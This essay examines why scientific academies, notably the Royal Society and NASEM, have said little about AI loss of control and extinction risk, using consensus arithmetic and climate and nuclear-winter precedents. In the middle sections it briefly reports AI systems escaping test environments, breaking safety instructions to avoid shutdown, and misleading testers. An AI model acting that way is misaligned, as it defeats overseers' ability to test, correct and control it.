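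Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check an answer. In November Anthropic announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language designed for verifying proofs, as the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). When checking is automatic, an AI system can try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that work.

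Hacking is similar, because an attempt to break into a computer usually succeeds or fails within seconds and the attacker can try again. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore a fair reason to expect rapid progress in cyberattacks. Developing a biological weapon is slower, because someone has to grow the organism and test it in a laboratory, and each attempt may take weeks. The Fellows had no good reason to assume that AI was improving at the same speed in cyberattacks and biological weapons.

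NASEM's work on cybersecurity and biology had examined dangerous abilities directly, so it gives a government better evidence about them than a mathematical proof about fluids does. The Fellows could have strengthened their case by citing it, at least on cyberattacks.

The largest gap is between dangerous abilities and loss of control. In every field on the Fellows' list, people could misuse an AI system that does exactly what they ask. A model could prove every theorem in a textbook and still shut down whenever its operators told it to. Greater skill would make a system harder to contain, but it is not evidence that the system would resist.

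Evidence on that has to come from elsewhere, such as Russell's argument about fixed goals or the cases in which AI models got out of poorly isolated test environments. On extinction, the Fellows said only that the warnings should not be dismissed as hype, which is a more modest claim than the word "emergency" might suggest. Their evidence supports that claim. If the models are as capable as the companies claim, exaggeration is no longer a good reason to ignore people like Coxon. But no mathematical result could show that his figure of 10% is right.

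The Royal Society could accept the first part of the argument without the last. A system that helped a small group attack hospitals and power stations across a country might justify calling AI an emergency, even if the system always followed instructions.

### The conference of 29 October

The Royal Society's most visible response was a meeting at its London headquarters, *Mathematics in the age of AI*. Green convened it with Jon Keating, another Oxford mathematician, whom Infobae describes as a vice-president of the Society. About 300 people attended in person. Luckhurst puts the online audience at 700, while Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) puts it at over 750.

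Green opened by saying that mathematics could be heading for a golden age but warned that "much of what we value is under threat", Plus Maths reported. The Society's description of the event covers AI's role in discovery and in checking proofs, the importance of human understanding, and the effects on publishing, recognition and young researchers. It does not mention any danger to humanity. The computer scientist Richard DeMillo reproduced the description on his blog, Number 10, in *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026).

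Much of the concern at the meeting was about who would control mathematical knowledge. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, feared that companies might keep discoveries behind paywalls. He contrasted them with the particle physics laboratory CERN, where a research board advised by scientific committees decides who can use the main accelerator. OpenAI and Anthropic were each contributing $5 million to a scheme that offered access to the most advanced models, but Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London pointed out that no institution in her native Romania could apply. Infobae reported that the meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for further talks with the companies.

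These problems are serious, but they are closer to the subject of a different letter. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, had warned on 11 September that the companies' goals were "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians. In AI safety, "misaligned" usually describes an AI system whose goals differ from those its developers intended, but the medallists applied it to the companies. They feared that a race to solve famous problems would damage the slow, human work of understanding them.

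The medallists' letter had over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The Fellows' letter had about 500 endorsements after two months. The comparison is rough, because the medallists were more famous and their letter got more attention, but it suggests that mathematicians agreed more easily about a threat to mathematics than about a threat to humanity.

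Luckhurst doubted that the Fellows had a conference in mind when they wrote to Nurse. They probably did not, since a meeting of mathematicians about mathematics does not convey a view about an emergency to ministers. The Society does not deserve all the blame for the change of subject, because Green, who had publicly championed the letter, was one of the two people who convened the meeting.

The Society published a summary note on 16 November, which it described as a record of some main points from the meeting, "reflecting the range of views expressed". So the Society was reporting what mathematicians had said and was not taking a position on AI.

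### No public reply

Searches of news coverage and the Society's statements up to early December found no written reply from Nurse. He may have answered privately, or the Society's Council may have discussed the letter without announcing it. The Society may also have contacted ministers without publicity, which would partly meet the Fellows' request.

The Society could publicise Fellows' views without a long study, a working group or a peer-reviewed report. In November 2025, for example, it published on its website a *Letter to the Prime Minister* in which Fellows criticised a review of the school curriculum. They wrote "as Fellows of the Royal Society" and warned that almost half of working-age adults had numeracy skills no better than those expected of children leaving primary school.

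The curriculum case makes it hard to argue that the Society's procedures kept it from doing anything quickly, though the two cases are not quite alike. The curriculum letter dealt with a government review that had just ended, and mathematics education is a familiar subject for a scientific academy. The Fellows who wrote about AI wanted the Society to speak to government on their behalf, which is a larger commitment than hosting a letter.

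Pressure from Fellows does not always work. In 2025 the Society resisted widespread calls from Fellows to expel Elon Musk over his role in cutting US research funding. Musk is also an academy member who has expressed concern about the pace of AI, although he owns an AI company. Times Higher Education reported that he was among those who backed a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for slower AI development.

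There appears to be no public record of members of another academy making a similar appeal to their own leaders, though an appeal made privately or in another language would be easy to miss. The 400 scientists who called for international oversight in October 2026 included academy members, but they did not ask an academy to adopt a position.

### What academy members as a whole believe

Some academy members reject the warnings, and most have said nothing in public. The Royal Society has roughly 1,800 Fellows and Foreign Members, so the original signatories make up about one in 40. More may be worried, because the letter came from mathematicians without significant ties to AI companies. The biologists, chemists and physicists who make up most of the Society had no part in it, and Tao agreed with it but could not sign.

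Open letters can also make a view look more common than it is. Suppose 200 Fellows were eligible to sign a letter and 42 did. The other 158 might disagree, might never have seen it, or might share the concern but dislike the wording. Fellows who were not particularly alarmed would not organise a rival letter to say so. Prominent signatories make the problem worse, because a warning from a Nobel laureate such as Hinton gets far more coverage than the fact that several hundred colleagues have said nothing.

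Interviews give a different impression from the letters. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an article in Understanding AI, draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at a major conference in July 2026. Many were optimistic about AI's near-term effect on their own work. But Jacob Tsimerman, one of that year's Fields medallists, had just announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, and he said he wanted to direct others into AI safety too. The interviews took place before the Navier–Stokes announcement, and mathematicians who expect AI to help their research may also fear that it will kill people.

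Surveys of researchers include people who would never sign a letter. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most, although a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems. The respondents were not a sample of academy members, who tend to be older and work mostly in other sciences.

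No academy appears to have polled its members on these risks. A useful poll would have separate questions on extinction, loss of control and misuse, since a member may take one seriously and doubt the others. It would also need a question on whether the academy should speak about them, because two Fellows of the Royal Society who both see a 5% chance of catastrophe might disagree about whether the Society should warn the government now or wait for better evidence.

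## Does the need for agreement keep disputed risks out of reports?

Scientists disagree about whether AI could escape human control, and every author of a consensus report has to accept its findings. One explanation for the gap in the academies' reports is that sceptics on a committee object to claims that divide experts, and the members then either soften those claims until nobody objects or drop them. This can happen without anyone wanting to suppress the claims.

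If this is right, academies would write least about the dangers experts disagree on most, while groups that need less agreement, or that publish their disagreements, would write more about them. The evidence partly supports this. The need for agreement probably weakens what scientists write about disputed dangers, and it may be why the academies have given no probabilities for loss of control. It does not explain well why they have never assessed the danger, because other groups of experts have written about it despite similar disagreements.

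### How a few doubts can remove a sentence

Suppose each member of a 15-person committee would accept the sentence "AI systems could escape human control within 20 years" with probability 0.90, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 accept it is 0.90^15, or about 0.21. If each member would accept it with probability 0.95, the chance rises to about 0.46, and at 0.99 it is about 0.86.

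A whole chapter is harder to agree on than one sentence. If a chapter makes ten claims and each of 15 committee members independently has a 99% chance of accepting each one, the chance that all the members accept every claim is about 22%.

Real committee members don't decide independently. They read the same evidence and argue about it for months, and a respected specialist may win over several colleagues at once. If all 15 always thought alike, the chance of agreement in the first example would be 0.90 rather than 0.21. The chance could also be lower than 0.21, because NASEM tries to include a range of perspectives on its committees, which makes at least one objection more likely. The arithmetic shows that unanimity can be unlikely even when most members have few doubts, but it doesn't give the odds for any actual committee.

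Members can also change the sentence. They might delete "within 20 years", or write that some experts think AI could escape human control within 20 years and others find the idea implausible. A sceptic can sign the second version because it is true whoever turns out to be right. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used this kind of wording in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, calling loss of control "uncertain but taken seriously by many experts".

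If the new wording raised each member's probability of accepting the sentence from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of unanimity would rise from 0.21 to 0.86. A minister who read the sentence would learn that the question was open, which she could not learn from a report that left it out, though she would not learn which side was right.

### Caution in climate assessments

The best evidence on whether scientific assessments understate dangers comes from climate science, where researchers can compare old forecasts with what happened. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that scientists have a habit of "erring on the side of least drama", meaning that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. The researchers reviewed earlier comparisons of forecasts with outcomes and, between 2008 and 2011, interviewed scientists who had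 studied or assessed the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

Most of the forecasts came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 sea level rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. However, the IPCC's later temperature forecasts were roughly right, and its first report overestimated both warming and sea-level rise.

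The ice sheet is the closest parallel to loss of control, because its rapid disintegration was a possible disaster that scientists could not model well. It could raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. In the decade before the IPCC's 2007 report, researchers saw parts of the ice changing much faster than their models had predicted.

The IPCC assumed that the flow of the ice would stay much the same, and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, with a caveat about what it had left out. It could instead have used the models with a warning, made rougher estimates using other methods, or presented its figure as a probable minimum. On the long-term future of Antarctica, it reported that there was "no consensus". Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

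This seems to fit the explanation, since the authors left out the part they could not settle, which lowered the published range. But failure to agree was only part of the reason. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) studied the decision using interviews and IPCC documents, and found that new observations had undermined an earlier consensus about the ice sheet. They also found that the way the IPCC chose its authors and organised their work made it harder to form a new consensus.

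Several IPCC authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had. Some of the alternative estimates were not yet peer reviewed, so even an author who didn't need anyone's agreement might have left them out.

Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues extended this research in *Discerning Experts* (2019), which examines assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the ice sheet. They found that assessors feel a need to present a single view, partly because they worry that officials will mistake disagreement for ignorance. The book recommends that assessors stop treating consensus as the goal and report disagreements openly.

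Three of them also explained, in a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, why consensus can be expected to lower estimates rather than just make them vaguer. Suppose everyone on a panel agrees that the sea could rise by half a metre, and a few members think it could rise by two metres. The panel will report the half metre, because everyone accepts it, and leave out the two metres. The consensus will be on the milder estimate whenever a few experts fear something much worse than the rest do.

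The same could happen with AI. A whole committee could easily agree that AI will help fraudsters, but probably not that it might kill everyone. The worried members would also refuse to sign a firm reassurance. This fits the academies' record quite well. They have hardly discussed extinction or loss of control, but the documents in the earlier survey do not dismiss either danger as negligible.

The climate research is limited evidence, because Brysse and colleagues studied only a few cases and acknowledged that other explanations were possible. They also found the same caution where there was no committee. In the 1980s, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic. Brysse and colleagues suspected that the tendency is stronger in groups but did not measure the difference.

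Some climate scientists dispute the wider claim that their field underestimated the problem. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard, one of the reviewers, wrote that climate scientists had made "broadly consistent projections" since at least the 1980s.

Tide gauges and satellites eventually showed that the IPCC's sea-level forecast was too low. No measurement can yet show whether the academies have understated the chance that AI causes extinction, and they have not understated it if the danger is not real.

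The IPCC also included the disputed ice in 2021, when it reported that sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. It labelled this finding "low confidence". Its authors still worked by consensus, and governments still had to approve the summary line by line. The need for agreement therefore did not keep the warning out, though it may have delayed it by 14 years.

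### How far AI experts disagree

An academy committee on loss of control would face more disagreement than the IPCC did. AI Impacts, a California research group, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for the group, all of whom had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

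Suppose 45% of these researchers think the risk is at least 10%, and an academy picks 15 of them at random. The chance that all 15 would hold the same view on whether the risk is that high is about 1 in 7,500, so the committee would almost certainly fail to agree on it. The committee could easily agree that AI researchers are divided on the question.

The survey is better evidence of disagreement than of the size of the risk. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. The typical (median) respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Other respondents got a narrower question, about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event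 cannot be more likely than the broader one, so many respondents were probably guessing.

Academy committees rely on months of discussion to reach agreement, but discussion doesn't necessarily produce it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade each other. At the end, the median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

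A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of dangers. In late 2025, 272 experts answered its questions in three rounds. After each round, they saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers. They rated 24 risks on a five-point severity scale and estimated the probability of each level of harm between 2025 and 2030.

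The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies took no further precautions. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and about 17% for misaligned AI, the category closest to loss of control. With practical, affordable precautions, the averages fell to about 12% and 9%.

These numbers are alarming, but "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. An expert who expected AI to cause a very expensive financial crash but no deaths could have given the same rating as one who expected a pandemic. So the figures aren't estimates of the chance of mass death, let alone extinction.

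The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes the participants as experts on AI risk from industry, academia, government and the community. People who study AI risk for a living are more likely than other scientists to think it is serious. A bank also funded the work and reviewed its design, although Saeri and colleagues report that it did not influence data collection or analysis.

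Averages can also hide how much people disagree. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 16.9% to 26.4% around the figure for dangerous capabilities, but this range shows the uncertainty in the average, and individual experts may have been much further apart. When the experts each chose their three greatest concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have got if everyone had chosen at random.

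Many participants also co-wrote the paper. They could do so without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because the paper reports what the group thought on average. An academy could likewise poll its members and report the average, without a committee having to agree on a number.

### Expert groups that wrote about loss of control

Several expert groups have covered loss of control while their members or their field disagreed about it, which is the strongest evidence against the explanation. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, 30 nations agreed to support a scientific report on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, and the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. In the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, Bengio's team defined loss of control and explained what abilities an AI system would need to cause it.

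They then described the disagreement in a passage that a divided academy committee could sign. The team wrote that experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time could not cause such an outcome, but had very different opinions about the next several years. Some thought the outcome implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

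More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and organisations backed it, according to techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026). The team dealt with uncertainty about the pace of AI in a similar way, without having to choose one forecast. The law firm Wiggin quotes a passage in which they considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at the same rate or "accelerate dramatically".

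The rules made this easier because the international panel that advised Bengio on the content "provided technical feedback only", according to the front matter of the UK government's 2026 edition. A panel member who thought loss of control was implausible could say so, but could not veto the chapter. On a NASEM committee, that person would be an author, and the report would need their approval.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences among its civil society reviewers. People at the Society evidently had the chance to see how a large group of scientists could write about loss of control without agreeing on it, although reviewing the report doesn't mean they endorsed it.

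The UN's scientific panel on AI is more like an academy committee, because its 40 members write its reports. The General Assembly set it up in 2025 to document scientific consensus and disagreement without recommending policies. The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel requires only "broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point".

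Under that rule, the panel wrote quite firmly about loss of control. It warned that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems get more freedom to act, and that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous ones. It cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It added that testing may not reveal the problem, because some systems can tell when they are being tested and can mislead the testers.

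The panel did not report any disagreement in its main passage on loss of control, although documenting disagreement is part of its job. The disclaimer at the front covers the whole report, so readers can't tell how many members had doubts about that passage. Such a disclaimer allows a panel to publish a disputed danger, but a government learns less from it than from Bengio's three-way description of expert opinion. The panel was more open about its uncertainty on biological weapons, listing the danger of AI helping people to create a pandemic among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

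Even with the looser rule, the agreed text is milder than what some members say on their own. Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations panel, said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users, the Croatian outlet tportal reported. The panel did write that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but its first example was misuse by novices. It did not discuss extinction, which Bengio had raised in *Science* two years earlier. Some softening would be expected if the need for agreement keeps disputed risks out of reports, but the panel may have left out extinction because it considered the risk too speculative.

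These two reports are not independent evidence, because Bengio led one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report several times. A chair who worries about losing control of AI is likely to make sure a report covers it, while a sceptical chair working under the same rules might have given it only a paragraph.

The Alan Turing Institute published a warning on 23 September 2026. According to NDTV, the institute saw a "realistic possibility" that AI systems would exceed human abilities at almost all important mental tasks within five years. It said human control "could disappear" if such systems made plans that institutions could not properly evaluate and acted faster than people could respond.

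NDTV's opening sentence applies "realistic possibility" to humans losing control within five years. In the passages it quotes, the institute used the phrase only about the arrival of such systems, and said loss of control would depend on what happened next. The phrase is also ambiguous. British intelligence analysts use it for a probability of roughly 40% to 50%, but many readers would take it to mean only that something could happen. Vague wording can make agreement easier, because someone who thinks the chance is 10% and someone who thinks it is 45% can both accept it.

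The Turing report is weaker evidence about consensus than the other two because a research institute, unlike an academy, doesn't have to speak for elected scientists from every field. But the report shows that a British scientific institution could publish a warning about loss of control within days of the Fellows' letter to Paul Nurse.

### Could an academy have done the same?

NASEM has published disagreement before. In its 2002 report on fuel-economy standards, most of the committee concluded that making cars smaller and lighter had probably caused extra traffic deaths. Two members disagreed, and the report includes their dissent as an appendix. A committee on AI could do the same if one or two members rejected a chapter on loss of control. Scientists may still prefer to avoid a public split, because it can make the whole report look less authoritative.

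A more important difference is the subject each group was given. The governments at Bletchley asked for a report on the risks of frontier AI in general, and the UN panel's remit is similarly broad, though it excludes military uses. Leaving loss of control out of such a report would be conspicuous, and a sceptic would have to argue for removing it. In a NASEM study of biology or cybersecurity, a member who wanted to cover loss of control would have to persuade the others to add a subject the sponsor had not asked about. The same 15 people, with the same views, might therefore write a chapter on loss of control for a general report and not mention it in a NASEM study.

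No academy committee in the earlier survey is known to have drafted an assessment of loss of control and then failed to agree on it, but deliberations are confidential, so such a failure could have gone unreported. The most likely case of disagreement keeping the subject out of a report is NASEM's study of safety-critical machine learning, whose committee explicitly excluded the wider debate about AI safety. The exclusion may have been a compromise between members who disagreed about whether to discuss that debate, or all of them may have thought it irrelevant to self-driving cars and factory robots.

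The G7 academies' 2024 statement is evidence that the need for consensus does not keep loss of control out altogether. Eight academies signed the statement, which includes a sentence about "greater risks to human control". Getting them to agree on that sentence should have been harder than getting 15 committee members to accept it. They may have managed it because they had to agree only on a recommendation, not on the reasons for it. An academy that thinks loss of control is likely and one that thinks it is a remote possibility can both ask for safety guarantees. The eight academies would have found it much harder to agree on how likely loss of control was, and the statement does not discuss that.

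## Do academies decline to assess dangers that have never occurred?

Academies try to report only what the evidence supports, and a danger that has never occurred leaves little evidence. Committee members might all accept that AI could one day escape human control and still leave the danger out of their report, because nobody has published evidence of it happening. If this standard explains why academies have said little about catastrophic AI risk, they should also have said little about other disasters that were only theoretical.

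Since 1974 academies have examined engineered bacteria, nuclear winter and self-replicating machines, although none of these had harmed anyone. In most of those cases, though, the committee could reason from physics, chemistry or biology that its members already trusted. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI systems will behave, so the academies' standard of evidence probably explains some of their reluctance to assess AI risk. It explains less now than in 2020, because researchers can experiment on the AI systems themselves.

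### Why the usual standard fits new dangers badly

The National Academies explain in the front matter of *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) that consensus reports document "the evidence-based consensus on the study's statement of task". Ministers trust an academy partly because it does not present its members' hunches as science. An academy can easily meet this standard when the danger is familiar. A committee assessing a blood-pressure drug, for example, can look up how many of the 20,000 patients in the drug's trials had strokes.

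It is easy to mistake a danger that has never occurred for one that cannot occur. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Even a shuttle with a 28% chance of exploding on each flight would complete nine flights in a row about 5% of the time. Human extinction will never appear in the record of past events, because nobody would be left to record it.

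Standards of evidence also vary between fields. Health officials rely heavily on randomised trials, while finance ministries set budgets using theoretical forecasts. An academy that wants something like a trial before it discusses loss of control is therefore choosing one of several possible standards.

### Inductive risk

The philosopher Heather Douglas explains in *Science Wars and Policy Wars* (2009) that evidence can never completely prove a theory, so scientists always have to decide when it is good enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison, but can accept with less certainty that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

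Rudner also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. They had no earlier detonations from which to estimate the risk.

Carl Hempel later named this problem inductive risk, meaning the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. He argued that nobody can set a sensible rule for accepting claims without deciding how bad each kind of error would be. Douglas applied the idea to toxicology in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Suppose researchers give rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and see slightly more cancer than in untreated rats. The larger the difference they require before blaming the dioxin, the fewer false alarms they will raise and the more real harm they will miss. They can reduce both errors only with a better experiment, such as one with more rats.

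Some philosophers argue that scientists should state how likely a claim is and leave politicians to weigh the consequences. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has already accepted the claim that 10% is the right number. Douglas added that scientists make many choices about methods and data that politicians never see, so politicians cannot correct for them.

Even if the objection is right, it does not justify saying nothing. An academy that left ministers to assess the consequences would still have to tell them the probability or explain why nobody can estimate it, and the academies have done neither for loss of control.

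### A threshold for warning

The argument can be put as a formula. Suppose an academy must decide whether to warn about a danger that is real with probability p. A false alarm costs society F, and a missed danger costs it L. Assume for now that a warning would prevent the harm, and count both correct decisions as free. The expected cost of warning is then (1 − p)F and the expected cost of silence is pL, so the academy should warn when

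pL > (1 − p)F

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + L) > F, or

p > F/(F + L)

If a false alarm would cost £1 billion in delayed products and a missed danger would cost £99 billion, an academy should warn when the chance of the danger exceeds 1%. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. A committee that refuses to mention a danger until it is 95% sure acts as if a false alarm were 19 times as costly as a missed danger, a ratio few scientists would defend for a pandemic.

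Warnings often fail, which raises the threshold. If a warning would prevent only a tenth of the expected damage, the academy should replace L with L/10. In the example above, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. An academy that expects ministers to ignore it therefore has some reason to wait for better evidence, even when the possible harm is very large.

### Would the formula justify warning about everything?

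If someone values human survival at £1 quintillion (10^18) and a false alarm still costs £1 billion, the threshold falls to about one in a billion. Nobody could show that a hostile alien invasion is less likely than that, so the academy would apparently have to warn about aliens too. With a large enough L, the formula seems to justify warning about anything.

This is a serious objection to using the formula mechanically. A government that received 500 such warnings a year would soon ignore all of them, including any true ones, so F increases with the number of warnings. Tiny probabilities are also mostly guesswork, and similar guesses can support the opposite conclusion. For example, someone could claim a one-in-a-billion chance that a warning about AI will delay the discovery of a vaccine that would have saved humanity.

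But an academy can also take a position between raising the alarm and staying silent by saying that a danger "cannot be excluded", as climate scientists did in 2021 about the most extreme sea-level rise. This takes less evidence than saying the danger is likely, and it does less damage to the academy's credibility if no disaster follows. Very implausible dangers cannot be excluded either, so the statement is useful to ministers only if it comes with a plausible account of how the harm would happen and what evidence would make it more or less likely.

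An academy can also study a danger without warning about it. If a study costs £2 million and the danger could cost £20 billion, then by the formula the study is worthwhile when the probability of the danger is above about one in 10,000, provided the study could produce findings that would prevent the harm. If the committee would only restate its members' initial opinions, the study is not worth doing, however severe the danger.

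### Engineered bacteria, 1974

In 1973 biologists at a conference in New Hampshire became worried about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, and asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into it. The Academy turned to Paul Berg of Stanford University. Berg had planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but had postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

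Berg and ten other scientists published their letter in *Science* in July 1974. They had almost no data on whether bacteria carrying recombinant DNA could make anyone ill. They gave no probability and wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They nevertheless asked scientists around the world to postpone experiments that might spread antibiotic resistance or toxin production among bacteria, and experiments that used genes from animal viruses.

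Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, which the US government relaxed once the dangers looked smaller than Berg's group had feared. The warning may still have been right, because it delayed some laboratories by only a few months and nobody knew in 1974 that the bacteria would not cause an epidemic.

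This precedent shows that a group working under an academy could recommend action on very little evidence. But the letter was short and did not go through the process for a full study, and its signatories were asking their own colleagues to stop. AI researchers inside companies are much less likely to stop at an academy's request.

### Nuclear winter, 1985 and 2025

Nuclear winter is a closer parallel, because an academy committee assessed a possible global catastrophe that nobody could test. In 1983 a study in *Science* argued that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cool the planet. Early that year, before the study appeared, the Department of Defense had asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess how a nuclear war would affect the atmosphere. The department did not ask about effects on living things, and the committee left them out.

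The National Research Council, which ran the academies' studies, published *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* in 1985. The committee used mathematical models of the atmosphere and studied natural events, such as volcanic eruptions, that had put large amounts of particles into the air. It assumed a war with about 6,500 megatons of explosions, roughly half the world's arsenal, and targets in or near about 1,000 of the largest urban areas.

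Many of the inputs were very uncertain. Limited data suggested that 1% to 6% of the material that burned in cities would turn into smoke. The committee assumed that moisture in the rising plumes would quickly remove half the smoke from city fires, though there was little direct evidence for or against this. Scientists had tested the atmospheric models only against much smaller natural changes. Some of the research the committee relied on had not yet been peer reviewed.

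In the academy's report, the committee disagreed with some reviewers of the draft, who thought the only valid conclusion was that nobody could yet calculate the effects. It argued, essentially as Rudner had, that with so much at stake, waiting for a strong scientific case might be unwise. It also thought that readers might mistake a report without conclusions for proof that the danger was not real, and that trying to calculate the effects would show which uncertainties mattered most.

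The committee concluded that there was a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone, unless at least one of the uncertain factors turned out to be mild or the scientists had overlooked something that would reduce the damage. It did not endorse any specific temperature forecast, and it recommended research to narrow the uncertainties.

In a memo to colleagues, most of them at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, Knox complained that the committee's report played down the uncertainties about smoke from fires (*The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*, 1984). He was still relieved that the report was as good as it was.

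Other scientific bodies also studied nuclear winter. The International Council of Scientific Unions, whose members included representatives of 70 national academies, assembled a team that drew on the work of scientists from 30 countries (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The Royal Society of Canada also published an assessment in 1985 and, like the American committee, considered a nuclear winter possible.

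An academy can miss a danger even when it looks for one. In 1975 the US National Research Council published a report on the long-term worldwide effects of nuclear explosions. Scientists had not yet recognised how important smoke was, so the report did not identify the main cause of a nuclear winter. A committee on AI could likewise reassure a government because nobody had yet thought of the most dangerous mechanism.

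Interest in nuclear winter faded after the 1980s. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, attributes this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics. It adds that uncertainty had undermined acceptance of the science.

Congress asked for a new assessment in its defence legislation for 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The assessment described four possible wars, ranging from a single explosion to an exchange of 2,000 warheads. It was more cautious than its predecessor in that the committee did no modelling of its own and did not say what each war would do to the climate. The committee explained that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to the fires, the smoke, the climate, the crops and society. If each step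 in a five-step forecast were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the final answer would be wrong by a factor of 32.

The committee's main finding was that researchers had done too little modelling and had not organised or tested it well enough. It recommended projects in which several teams would run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the National Academies wanted less focus on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) reported that scientists were divided.

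Some of this caution was justified. Nuclear arsenals had shrunk, and many older studies assumed far larger wars than are now possible. The 2025 report also described severe possible effects, including a large loss of the sunlight that marine life needs. But it contained less information about how bad a particular war would be than the rough estimates of 1985 did. The 2025 committee had better science to draw on, so weaker evidence cannot fully explain the difference, and academies evidently have some freedom in how they apply their standard.

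### Machines and organisms that do not exist yet

Academies have also assessed a danger and found little to worry about. In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Newspapers were discussing "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny machines copy themselves until they consume everything around them. The engineer Eric Drexler had described the idea in 1986.

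The two academies published *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* in July 2004, with an annex on self-replicating machines. They found nothing in the peer-reviewed literature suggesting such machines were possible, and noted that engineers did not know how to build a self-replicating mechanical device at any size. They expected none in the foreseeable future and advised regulators to concentrate on other risks.

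The academies were much more cautious about nanoparticles, which manufacturers were already making. Little was known about how these particles affected health, but they resembled other fine particles that were known to harm people's lungs. The academies recommended avoiding their release into the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more. The same working group set aside grey goo, another poorly understood danger, because it required a machine nobody could make.

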